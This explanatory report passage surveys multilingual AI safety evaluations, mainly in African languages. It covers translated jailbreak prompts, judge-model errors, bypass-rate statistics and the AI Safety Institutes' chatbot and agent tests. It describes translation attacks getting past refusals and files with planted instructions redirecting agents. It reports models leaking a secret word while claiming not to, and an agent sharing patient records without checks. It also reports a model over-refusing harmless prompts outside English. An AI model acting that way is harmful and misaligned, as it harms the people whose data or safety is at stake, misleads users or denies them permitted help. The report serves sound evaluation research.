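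All these results come from plain requests. Akinode and colleagues also tried an automated attack that makes several attempts at each request and counts it as a success if any attempt works. Against GPT-5.2, this raised the attack success rate on the translated prompts from 1% to 5% in English, and from about 3% to 24% in the African languages. A model that looks almost equally safe in every language under plain requests may therefore be much easier to attack in some of them. The size of the gap is uncertain because every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to misclassify a harmless answer as harmful, and the judge is weaker in the African languages.

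### What the judge's mistakes do to the results

Three native speakers per language checked the judge by labelling five models' responses to 50 prompts, 1,500 responses in all. Akinode and colleagues later compared two newer judges with the same human labels.

| Judge | Swahili | Hausa | Chichewa | Yoruba | Igbo | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 69% | 66% | 61% | 58% | 57% |
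| Gemini 3.5 | 75% | 76% | 71% | 67% | 65% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 74% | 68% | 69% | 67% | 60% |

The newer judges agreed more with the native speakers in every language except Swahili, but the gains are modest, partly because the task is hard for people too. For 36 of the 250 Amharic responses, the three speakers chose three different labels, and the agreement figures exclude those cases.

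For comparison, the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) cites agreement of over 80% between GPT-4 and people in English, on the somewhat different task of rating chatbot answers. The survey found 650 papers that mention LLM judges in a large archive of language-technology research. Only 33 of them used one in multilingual or low-resource settings, and four of those judged safety or toxicity. Most relied on a single judge, and the survey warns of a general tendency to trust the verdicts too much.

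The native speakers' totals hint at which way the judge errs, which an agreement rate doesn't show. Here they are next to GPT-4.1's results for the same five models in the same six languages.

| Response | GPT-4.1, main results | Native speakers, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 18% | 33% |
| Refusal | 66% | 35% |
| Deflection | 16% | 32% |

The two columns come from different samples of prompts, so the judge's errors may not account for the whole difference. But the mix of prompt sets is unlikely to explain it. Even on the locally written prompts, where the models refused least, GPT-4.1 classified 56% of responses as refusals for the four models with complete results, compared with the native speakers' 31%. Unless the 50 prompts were unusually hard, GPT-4.1 probably labels many responses as refusals that a native speaker would not.

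This affects some headline numbers more than others. The fall in refusals looks reliable, because the native speakers counted even fewer refusals than the judge did. The finding that attack success hardly rises is much less certain, because it rests on a difference of 1.4 percentage points, measured by a judge that disagrees with native speakers on about a third of responses. No one labelled a matching English sample by hand, so it is unclear how much human labels would change the English figures. Grok-4 also looks less safe when native speakers do the labelling. They found harmful answers in 20% of its responses, compared with the judge's average of 9%. Correcting statistically for the judge's errors could reduce the uncertainty, but only with human labels from the same prompts.

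### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, scored by people

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, avoided the problem by using human scorers. They wrote or adapted 400 openly harmful English prompts for Nigerian settings, then produced versions in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language scored about 120 responses from each of six models, recording separately whether the response was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt.

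| Model | Harmful: English | Yoruba | Pidgin | Understood: English | Yoruba | Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 68% | 28% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 82% | 8% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 74% | 31% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 99% | 8% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 50% | 72% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 98% | 92% | 98% |

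Attack success rose for four of the six models in Pidgin but only two in Yoruba, although according to the paper's summary it rose for most models in the Nigerian languages. By attack success alone, Qwen3 would be the safest model in Yoruba, at 1%, but it understood only 8% of the prompts. Some models just repeated the question or produced the same Yoruba greeting over and over.

The Pidgin results give a rough idea of what such a model would do if it understood more. Qwen3 understood 87% of the same requests in Pidgin and gave harmful answers to 28%, twice its English rate. Llama 3.1 shows the same pattern, with harmful answers rising from 11% in Yoruba to 46% in Pidgin. The languages differ in other ways too, but it is unlikely that either model had better safeguards in Yoruba, where Llama 3.1 refused no requests and Qwen3 refused 1%.

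A model that understands more prompts doesn't necessarily give more harmful answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts, refused 55% and gave harmful answers to 6%. Aya 101 understood only 28%, although Cohere trained it on 101 languages including Yoruba, so training a model on a language doesn't guarantee that it will understand prompts in that language or answer them safely.

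The comprehension scores aren't fully reliable, because the scorers seem to have treated refusals inconsistently. According to the scores, GPT-4o mini understood 50% of prompts in English and 72% in Yoruba, which can't be right. It refused 47% of the English prompts, and the scorers seem to have marked most of those refusals as failures to understand. They did not do this for Gemini, which refused 69% in English and still scored 98%. The inconsistency affects the Yoruba scores less, because every model except Gemini refused at most 1% of Yoruba requests.

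## Two 2026 studies in which the choice of measure changes the result

Akinode and colleagues gave misunderstood prompts their own label. Two other 2026 studies kept only two labels, safe and unsafe, but changed the calculation. A team at Stanford University found that more than a third of the model configurations it tested were least safe in English. A researcher at a language-data company looked only at prompts that models had answered safely in English, and found that the models often answered the same prompts unsafely in low-resource languages. Both results can be true because the two calculations measure different things.

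### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An attack success rate can rise because the model is weak, because the prompts are hard to refuse, or because something goes wrong in one language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method for estimating a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the test-taker is a language model and the questions are harmful prompts. The probability of a safe response is

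P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), a function that turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when x is zero and approaches 1 as x grows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | 2 |
| δ | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) this model is in this language | −0.3 |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | 0 |
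| γ | How much harder the language makes prompts in general | 0.5 |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond γ | 1 |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 1 |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. With the invented values, the model gives a safe response in English with probability σ(2) = 0.88. In the other language the sum is (2 − 0.3) − (0 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.2, and the probability falls to 0.55. An ordinary success rate would show only that failures rose from 12% to 45%. The formula also shows that most of the rise is specific to this prompt, because without τ the probability would fall only to 0.77. A lower α makes the prompt less informative. With α at 0.5, the probability would fall from 0.73 to 0.52.

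A model can also be safer outside English, which happens whenever δ is larger than γ + τ. If δ were +0.8 and τ were zero, the probability in the other language would be σ(2.3) = 0.91.

The responses alone can't determine all these values. If every prompt is harder in Swahili, the formula could attribute the difficulty to γ or spread it over all the τ values. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most alike across the languages and held τ close to zero for them. They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew which prompts were alike. When half the prompts had extra difficulty in some language, in a mix resembling their real data, 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong. The division between γ and τ is therefore approximate. The finding about English doesn't depend on that division, since it also appears in the plain failure rates.

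### Twenty-two configurations that failed most in English

The team used all of MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' set of 315 prompts in ten languages. They tested 16 models from five companies, mostly small or fast versions such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran most models at four levels of randomness in word choice, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 judged.

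| Family | Unsafe responses, all ten languages | Configurations that failed most in English |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |

The figure of 22 out of 61 makes the pattern look broader than it is, because it counts four settings of one model separately even though they are nearly the same system. Counted by model, English was worst for six of the 16: the four Grok models, the one DeepSeek model and one of the two Claude models. If language made no difference, English would still come last among the ten languages for one or two of the 16 models by chance. DeepSeek and Claude also failed so rarely that English may have come last by a small margin.

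The difference is large for Grok. Across all its configurations, 22.0% of English responses were unsafe, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. In the versions that answer without reasoning first, the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Akinode and colleagues used different prompts and a different judge, and also found that Grok-4 gave harmful answers less often in African languages than in English.

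Grok might have looked safer only because it misunderstood more requests. Zhang and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4.1 mini flag responses that showed a failure to understand the language. It flagged 2.2% of Grok's responses in the three low-resource languages combined, with the highest share, 4%, in Javanese. Excluding these responses changed the unsafe rate by less than one percentage point in every language.

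The narrow check counted any response that engaged with the content as understood, so an answer to a misread request could pass. TukaBench's "deflected" label covers much more, so the 2.2% can't be compared with its deflection rates. But misunderstanding would have to be very common to explain Grok's results. Grok would have had to misread about 31% of the requests in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and 45% in Bengali for its unsafe rate among understood requests to match the English rate. Even TukaBench's broad label covered only about 11% of responses in Swahili. The Stanford team also read 300 pairs of prompts and responses from configurations that failed most in English, and found that the model gave detailed help in English where it had briefly refused in the low-resource language.

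Grok's refusals could still be indiscriminate. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, a 2026 paper on translated benchmarks, describes a model that refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language but refused harmless ones far more often outside English. It refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other eleven languages. A test made up only of harmful prompts would not penalise these extra refusals. MultiJail has no harmless prompts, so the Stanford results can't show whether Grok recognises harm better in Bengali or just refuses more prompts of every kind.

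The judge is another source of doubt. Two of the paper's authors checked its safe-or-unsafe verdicts on 300 responses and agreed with 93% and 97% of them. Only 30 of the responses were in Swahili, and they read those through Google Translate. In TukaBench, native speakers found harmful answers from Grok-4 about twice as often as the automated judge did. A similar error in the Stanford data would remove much of Grok's advantage in Swahili.

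Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, with 53 configurations and one response per prompt. Again 22 configurations failed most in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. They present this as evidence that the reversal isn't limited to MultiJail, which is reasonable. But which models show a reversal also depends partly on the choice of prompts, so "Grok is safer outside English" is too general a conclusion.

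The Stanford team doesn't know why the reversal happens. Companies may simply have trained their models towards different balances of helpfulness and caution.

### What translation quality and chance contributed

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 945 human translations (315 prompts in each language). They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, together 11% of the total. But across the whole dataset, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of a particular prompt in a particular language.

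Bad translations mattered much more among the extreme cases. In Bengali, a request about stealing a car was mistranslated as a question about warming one up, and models "failed" on it far more often than the formula predicts from their English responses. Some of those failures may be harmless answers, because the translated question was itself harmless.

The car prompt also affects the paper's finding that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top. It accounts for eight of the 18 theft entries among the 100 largest values of τ. Without those eight, the average for theft would fall from 4.0 to about 2.1, lower than for most other kinds of harm. Weapons and fraud would still rank high, so the broader pattern may hold.

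The 1% figure can't be applied to studies that use machine translation, where bad translations may be far more common. It is also less certain for Swahili and Javanese, since no native speaker rated those prompts. The team relied instead on automatic quality scores, which agreed only weakly with human ratings in the languages that had both.

Low-resource languages did stand out in two ways. By the formula's estimates, 44% of the prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's general effect, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. Models also answered less consistently in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, where a larger share of prompts drew safe responses on some of the ten tries and unsafe ones on others. English had the fewest such prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer half the time, a single try has an even chance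 of missing it.

Still, the language of a prompt on its own is a weak predictor of whether the response will be safe. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the safety of responses they had held back, scoring each method on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Language alone scored 0.53, the model alone scored 0.70, and the full formula scored 0.94.

### Counting only prompts that were safe in English

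Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The study asks how often translating a prompt gets past a safeguard that worked in English. It therefore uses a conditional rate:

bypass rate = prompts answered safely in English but unsafely in the other language ÷ all prompts answered safely in English

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts in English and answers 90 of them safely. In language X, it answers 27 of those 90 unsafely. The bypass rate is 27/90, or 30%. The ten prompts it answered unsafely in English are excluded, however it answers them in X. Averaged over the languages, Migone's bypass rates ranged from 21.9% for the most resistant model to 44.4% for the least resistant.

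This is a sensible measure for someone worried about attackers with a translation tool. It is a poor one for comparing how safe a model is in two languages, because it counts changes in only one direction. Here is an invented model that is much safer in X than in English:

| Response in English | Unsafe in X | Safe in X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Unsafe | 9 | 31 | 40 |

Unsafe responses fall from 40% in English to 15% in X, but the bypass rate is 10%, because 6 of the 60 prompts that were safe in English became unsafe in X. The rate leaves out the 31 prompts that were unsafe in English and became safe in X. Because it can't be negative, it wouldn't reveal the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found in Grok. Anyanwu and colleagues used a simpler measure, the attack success rate in Yoruba or Pidgin minus the rate in English, which can be negative. For Aya 101 in Yoruba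 it was −35 percentage points, which they attributed to the model's poor comprehension of Yoruba.

Chance also raises the bypass rate. Suppose a model always refuses 60 of 100 prompts and answers each of the other 40 unsafely half the time, in both English and X. In the English run, about 20 of those 40 get safe answers by chance, so 80 prompts count as safe. In X, about half of those 20 get unsafe answers. That makes about 10 of the 80 prompts that were safe in English unsafe in X, a bypass rate of 12.5%, although the model is unsafe 20% of the time in both languages.

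More generally, suppose that a prompt's chance of drawing an unsafe response, p, is the same in both languages and that the two responses are independent. The expected bypass rate is then the sum of p(1 − p) over all prompts, divided by the sum of (1 − p). It is zero only if every prompt either always draws an unsafe response or never does.

A researcher could measure this effect by running the English prompts a second time. In the example, 12.5% of the prompts that were safe in the first English run would be unsafe in the second, and the researcher could subtract that figure from the rate in X. Neither Migone's abstract nor the published description of the study's method mentions a second English run.

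Under the same assumptions, however, the bypass rate expected from chance alone can't exceed the model's ordinary failure rate in English. For a model that fails on 5% of English prompts, that would be at most 5%, far below 21.9%. Chance could explain a large part of the bypass rate for a model that fails on 30%.

### The link to Welo Data

Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data, which sells multilingual AI training data, according to a January press release (Welo Data, 2026). Some months earlier, the company had announced a study of ten models in 79 languages, with the data scientist David Harper as lead author (Welo Data, 2025). The company's report on that study has almost the same title as Migone's paper, so the two very probably analyse the same responses.

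Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* ends by offering to evaluate readers' models, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. The study's prompts came from published collections, including AdvBench, HarmBench and MultiJail. Commercial machine translation converted them into 78 languages, and people checked samples. An automated grader labelled about 210,000 responses as safe or unsafe, which works out to roughly 266 prompts per model and language.

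The company also reports ordinary unsafe rates, which don't have the bypass rate's problem with chance. For the models that lost the most, unsafe responses rose by 20–25 percentage points between English and the low-resource languages. For other models, they rose by about 15 points or by 6–9 points. The rate changed by less than 6 points in a last group, because its models were often unsafe in every language. These rates also support the conclusion that most of the models did worse in low-resource languages, though that conclusion still depends on the translations and the grader.

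The press releases give a more dramatic figure, that low-resource languages can make a harmful response four to five times as likely. It comes from the best-protected categories, such as hate and discrimination, where the rate of unsafe responses rose from under 10% in English to 40–50% in "several" languages.

### Broken translations and an unstable ranking

Welo Data reported that language family was a strong predictor of failure. The odds of an unsafe response were 60–90% higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Niger-Congo includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. For example, if 25% of responses were unsafe in the Indo-European languages, odds 60–90% higher would mean that 35–39% were unsafe in the other two families. The company attributed the pattern to how little data these languages have.

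Migone confirms that bypasses concentrate in some language families and that the models broadly share this pattern, but cautions that the shared order is confounded with broken translations. Machine translation tends to be worst in the languages with the least text. If those languages also have the highest bypass rates, the cause could be weak safeguards, garbled prompts or both.

Migone also found that the riskiest languages differ from model to model, and this result held under every control in the study. All ten models received the same translations, so a garbled prompt is less likely to explain a difference between two of them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, shows similar variation on translated prompts. Attacks on the open model Olmo-32B succeeded 25.8% of the time in Albanian and 7.8% in Amharic, while attacks on Llama-70B succeeded less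 often in Albanian (4.0%) than in Amharic (9.6%). A list of "dangerous languages" based on one model is therefore a poor guide to another.

The ranking of the models is even less stable. Migone calculated the bypass rate from the same responses under three versions of the condition on English safety, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between versions.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A answers 90 of 100 prompts safely in English but 27 of those 90 unsafely in X, a bypass rate of 30%. Model B answers only 60 safely in English and 15 of those 60 unsafely in X, a rate of 25%, so B looks safer. But B's rate leaves out the 40 prompts it failed in English, probably the hardest ones. Suppose both models answered the same 55 prompts safely in English, and A fails on 11 of these in X while B fails on 14. On those prompts, the rates are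 20% for A and 25% for B, so A looks safer. A buyer choosing between two chatbots for use in Nigeria should rely on such a ranking only if it holds under several reasonable ways of calculating the rate.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the two studies beside TukaBench. The details of Migone's prompts and translations come from Welo Data's account.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Migone | Akinode and colleagues |
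|---|---|---|---|
| Languages besides English | 9, three of them low-resource | 78, all low-resource | 7, all African |
| Prompts | MultiJail | Several published sets | JailbreakBench, adapted and new prompts |
| Translation | By people | By machine, with samples checked | By machine, corrected by native speakers |
| Labels | Safe, unsafe | Safe, unsafe | Harmful, refused, deflected |
| Main result | English worst in 22 of 61 configurations | Bypass rates of 21.9–44.4% | Harmful answers: 15.8% in English, 17.2% in African languages |

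The choice of languages probably matters a great deal. The only African language in the Stanford study is Swahili, which was also the one closest to English in TukaBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe responses at most 4.4% of the time across the ten languages in the Stanford study. In TukaBench, it failed on about a tenth of the translated prompts in Swahili but more than half in Yoruba. The prompts also differed, but testing this model only in MultiJail's languages would not have revealed its high failure rate in Yoruba. Most of Migone's 78 languages are absent from both other studies.

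Studies that use the same benchmark can get opposite results. Marx and Dunaiski also used MultiJail and found English the safest language for all seven of their models, including one from DeepSeek and one from the Grok family. But they used only 47 of the prompts and translated them by machine. The Stanford figures are based on 3,150 responses per configuration and language, so chance affects them much less, but they cover different versions of the models and a wider set of prompts.

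Prompts can also measure something other than safety. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test of Llama-3.1-8B that included requests for song lyrics. The model reproduced lyrics in English but could not write fluent ones in Yoruba, so it looked safer in Yoruba only because it was less able. On the other 75 prompts, it gave no unsafe responses in English and 35 out of 375 in five other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. MultiJail scores a refusal as safe even when the prompt is harmless. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 English prompts in MultiJail, it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about protecting one's credit card from criminals.

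When answers are labeled only safe or unsafe, how a study treats useless answers can decide the result. The judge in the Stanford study could exclude a response from the analysis by marking it irrelevant or incoherent, but did so for only 0.7% of responses. A refusal counted as unsafe if it leaked some useful detail and as safe if it gave only vague information. TukaBench would class many vague or evasive answers as deflections. Among the nine models with results by language, leaving out deflections widens the gap in the rate of harmful answers between English and Yoruba from 8 percentage points to 13.

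Developers may also have trained their models on AdvBench and MultiJail, which have been public since 2023. If they used only the English originals, the models would look safer in English than they are, which would exaggerate the gap with other languages and raise Migone's bypass rates. If they also used MultiJail's translations, safety would be overstated in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese too, but not in Yoruba or most of Migone's languages. None of the three studies tests for this. TukaBench's locally written prompts were new at the time of testing, and on these the models did no better in English than in the African languages, though filtering with GPT-5.2 explains part of that result.

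## Government safety institutes test two models in Kiswahili and nine other languages

The Stanford team read its Swahili responses through Google Translate. More than a year earlier, a group of government institutes had run a test in which a Kenyan team graded the Swahili responses. (The institutes call the language Kiswahili, as its speakers do.)

The test was the second joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Nine countries and the European Union formed the network in November 2024, and Kenya was its only African member, as Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reported. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore led the test, and every member except the United States took part.

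Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published the first findings in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The full results are in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which first came out in June 2025.

### How the institutes tested and graded the models

The teams tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), two models that anyone can download, in English, Kiswahili, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Participants translated the prompts by hand and by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, though some languages got only part of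 the set, including Cantonese, which had no jailbreaking prompts.

The jailbreaking prompts tested whether a user could get a model to break earlier instructions, for instance by revealing a password. In one of them, the model acts as a bank's chatbot that may discuss only the logged-in customer's account, and the user asks for someone else's balance. So a failure in this category doesn't necessarily mean the model helped with a violent crime or gave dangerous instructions. The teams put the operator's instructions and the user's message into a single prompt. Many real products keep them separate, so these failure rates may not apply to deployed chatbots.

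A third model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human reviewers made the same two judgments for the languages they knew, and the published rates use the human verdict wherever it differed from the model's. An acceptable response had to be both safe and relevant. Because a safe answer could be rated unacceptable for being irrelevant, and some prompts were harmless, the acceptability rate is not simply 100% minus the attack success rate.

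### Small gaps on average, large ones on jailbreaking

On average, 85.1% of Model A's responses were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of Model B's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model is which. Model A stayed above 80% in every language and Model B above 60%. Scores in the other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language.

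The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable responses to only about half of these prompts. With 251 prompts, the margin of error at 50% is about 6 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the poor result. A shortage of available text doesn't explain it either, since Japanese and Korean have far more than Kiswahili.

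The Korean team compared the same jailbreaking prompts in Korean and English. It counted both the cases where the attack worked only in Korean (98) and those where it worked only in English (29), whereas Migone's bypass rate does not count both. The difference is good evidence that the models were more vulnerable to these prompts in Korean. The Canadian team found no such imbalance for Cantonese on its privacy and intellectual property prompts.

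On privacy, by contrast, English acceptability was below that of the best other language, by about 8 percentage points for Model A and 14 for Model B, or roughly 12 and 21 responses out of 148. The gap between English and a typical language was smaller. Reviewers noticed that English answers often opened with a warning and then helped anyway. The models may have had more usable detail to offer in English.

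Different reviewers graded different languages, so a strict team could make its language look less safe. Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the responses rather than from the reviewers' judgement. But four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. A difference of a few points between two languages could easily come from the reviewers.

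### What the Kenyan team saw

In Kiswahili, the two models differed sharply in most harm categories, by as much as 31 percentage points. A Kenyan company choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 couldn't tell from the published results which one did better.

The Kenyan team's notes describe several kinds of failure but don't count them. When asked for instructions for an illegal activity, one model gave some of the steps before stating that the activity was illegal. Another response revealed a secret word while claiming that it would not. In some cases, the model clearly refused the same prompt in English. A program that searches for refusal phrases, like the one Faruna used, could score these failures as safe.

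Many responses mixed Kiswahili with English, and some were entirely in English. Others repeated the prompt or answered a different question. For example, one response to a harmless question about what to do after someone hacks a tax account gave directions for viewing past transactions. The judge marked that answer unacceptable, although its main fault was being unhelpful.

The judge also had trouble identifying refusals. It recorded no refusal for one response that began with "Samahani, siwezi" (Sorry, I can't), but overall it labelled significantly more Kiswahili responses as refusals than the Kenyan reviewers did. TukaBench's judge appears to have done the same in African languages.

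### Why the judge still looked accurate in Kiswahili

These notes are hard to reconcile with the published disagreement rates. The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). Kiswahili is not on the list, so its rate was at most 5%.

The most likely explanation is that these rates cover only the verdict on acceptability. A judge can overlook the refusal in "Samahani, siwezi" and still call the response acceptable, and a human reviewer would agree that it is acceptable. In the Japanese team's counts for one model's answers to 400 prompts, the judge missed 85 of the 152 refusals that reviewers identified, but disagreed with the reviewers about acceptability in only 40 cases.

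A rate below 5% could still include everything the Kenyan team described. If the team graded the full set for both models, 5% would be about 70 responses.

According to the Japanese team, the reviewers could also see the judge's verdicts while making their own. People tend to lean towards an answer they have already seen, so the true rate of disagreement may have been higher in every language.

The low rate for Kiswahili is therefore some evidence that the judge could tell acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, but not that it could count refusals. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse such a judge, because many of the studies described earlier rely on refusal rates.

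### Single runs and old models

The published results come from a single run in each language. The teams repeated some tests beforehand, including three runs in English and two in Japanese, and found the totals consistent enough. They reported no repeat runs in Kiswahili, where the Stanford study later found models less consistent than in English.

Most languages also had few reviewers and little cross-checking. Many prompts kept foreign names and settings, including questions about Japanese celebrities, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle questions a Kenyan user might ask about mobile-money scams or local politics. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are now old, and their scores do not show how the models people use in late 2026 would perform.

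The exercise is still useful as a trial of the method. Singapore AISI reported that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until people checked them and found errors in several languages, particularly those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

### Agents that can act on a request

The Network's next exercise tested AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out using tools such as email or a web browser. An agent that misjudges a request may take a harmful action, such as sending money, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. The Network published the results in July 2025, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

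This time the languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Each of two models attempted 156 tasks per language using simulated tools. All the tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, which included phishing and impersonation.

The criteria for passing depended on the task. If the user asked for something malicious, the agent had to refuse outright. In other tasks, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, such as an order to send private data to a stranger. The agent passed these if it neither followed the planted instruction nor refused the user's request. In the remaining tasks, the request was harmless but vague or risky, and the agent had to complete it safely or ask for clarification.

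The larger model passed an average of 46% of tasks across the languages, and the smaller one 23%. English was slightly ahead overall, but only because of the larger model. Kiswahili was close to the average, with the larger model passing 50.6% and the smaller one 19.9%. The breakdown by type of task below is more informative. Its English figures come from the Japanese team's grading and its Kiswahili figures from the Kenyan team's.

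| Type of task | Larger model, English | Larger model, Kiswahili | Smaller model, English | Smaller model, Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request (93 tasks) | 49% | 33% | 33% | 13% |
| Harmless request with a planted instruction (38) | 66% | 79% | 8% | 32% |
| Harmless but vague or risky request (25) | 68% | 72% | 28% | 28% |

Both models refused fewer malicious requests in Kiswahili than in English, but both did better against planted instructions. These differences partly cancel out in the overall pass rate. The better results on planted instructions may not reflect better safeguards, because an agent could pass simply by failing to act on the instruction, and Seah and colleagues saw agents treat such instructions as ordinary text. Some of the differences may also come from the graders, and the second and third rows are based on few tasks.

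The smaller model did not refuse any of the 29 malicious Kiswahili requests that involved sensitive information. The larger one was more careful but sometimes easily persuaded. In one task it shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented.

These pass rates also mix safety with competence. An agent that couldn't use its tools failed the vague or risky tasks even if it did no harm. In English, the agent failed about 30% of harmless tasks because it couldn't carry them out. A pass rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean the agent caused harm in the other 80%.

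Two automated judges graded the agents, and both did badly in Kiswahili. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, they disagreed with the Kenyan reviewers on about 38% and 42% of the tasks, compared with averages of about 23% and 28% across all languages. The reviewers passed only about 35% of the Kiswahili runs, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have disagreed with them slightly less often than either automated judge.

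Disagreement in Kiswahili was much higher than the earlier rate of 5% or less, but the two exercises used different judges and very different tasks. Grading an agent means following a whole series of actions, and disagreement was high in every language. After complaints about the first exercise, the organisers also kept the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main grading sheet, so some of the rise in Kiswahili may be disagreement that the earlier set-up had hidden.

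### Multilingual testing since 2025

The institutes have since run more tests, but few are relevant to African languages. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (January 2026) described a joint exercise with South Korea on agents that leak data during routine office work. The exercise repeated every scenario ten times per model, which fixed the problem of single runs, but the published results don't compare languages.

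In that exercise, Singapore found that the best model handled data fully safely in 57% of runs, while South Korea measured 35% for the same model. The teams attributed such gaps to differences in how they built their tests. A gap of 10 or 15 points between two languages is therefore hard to interpret unless the same team ran both tests, as Singapore did for the main results in 2025.

Singapore also held a red-teaming challenge in 2026 with experts from 14 Asia-Pacific countries. The experts found that weaknesses in AI applications were more pronounced in regional languages than in English, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*. Outside the Network, the mobile industry association GSMA has supported a collection of 4,216 tests in African languages and mixed-language prompts, described in its *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*.

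The Network has meanwhile turned to writing guidance. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that members agreed on the need to consider different languages and cultures. The first detailed guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It advises testers to run each item several times and to check automated judges against human verdicts on a representative sample. Both practices would have helped in the Kiswahili tests, but the guide explicitly excludes refusal testing and agent evaluations, which made up most of the Network's Kiswahili testing.

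A representative sample can also hide a judge's weakness in one language if most of the sample is in others. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends validating the judge separately in each language and reporting results by language instead of as a single score. The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but the advice applies equally to fraud in Kiswahili.

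Kenya was still one of the Network's ten members when they met in Seoul in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's next round of guidance will focus particularly on agents.

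## Why refusals weaken across languages and whether training can fix it

In the institutes' tests, a model sometimes refused a prompt in English but answered the same prompt in Kiswahili. There are three common explanations. The model may have learned the language without learning to refuse in it, it may have misunderstood the prompt, or it may have split the text into pieces too small to make sense of. More safety training would help with the first problem but do little for the other two.

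### Safety training, comprehension and tokens

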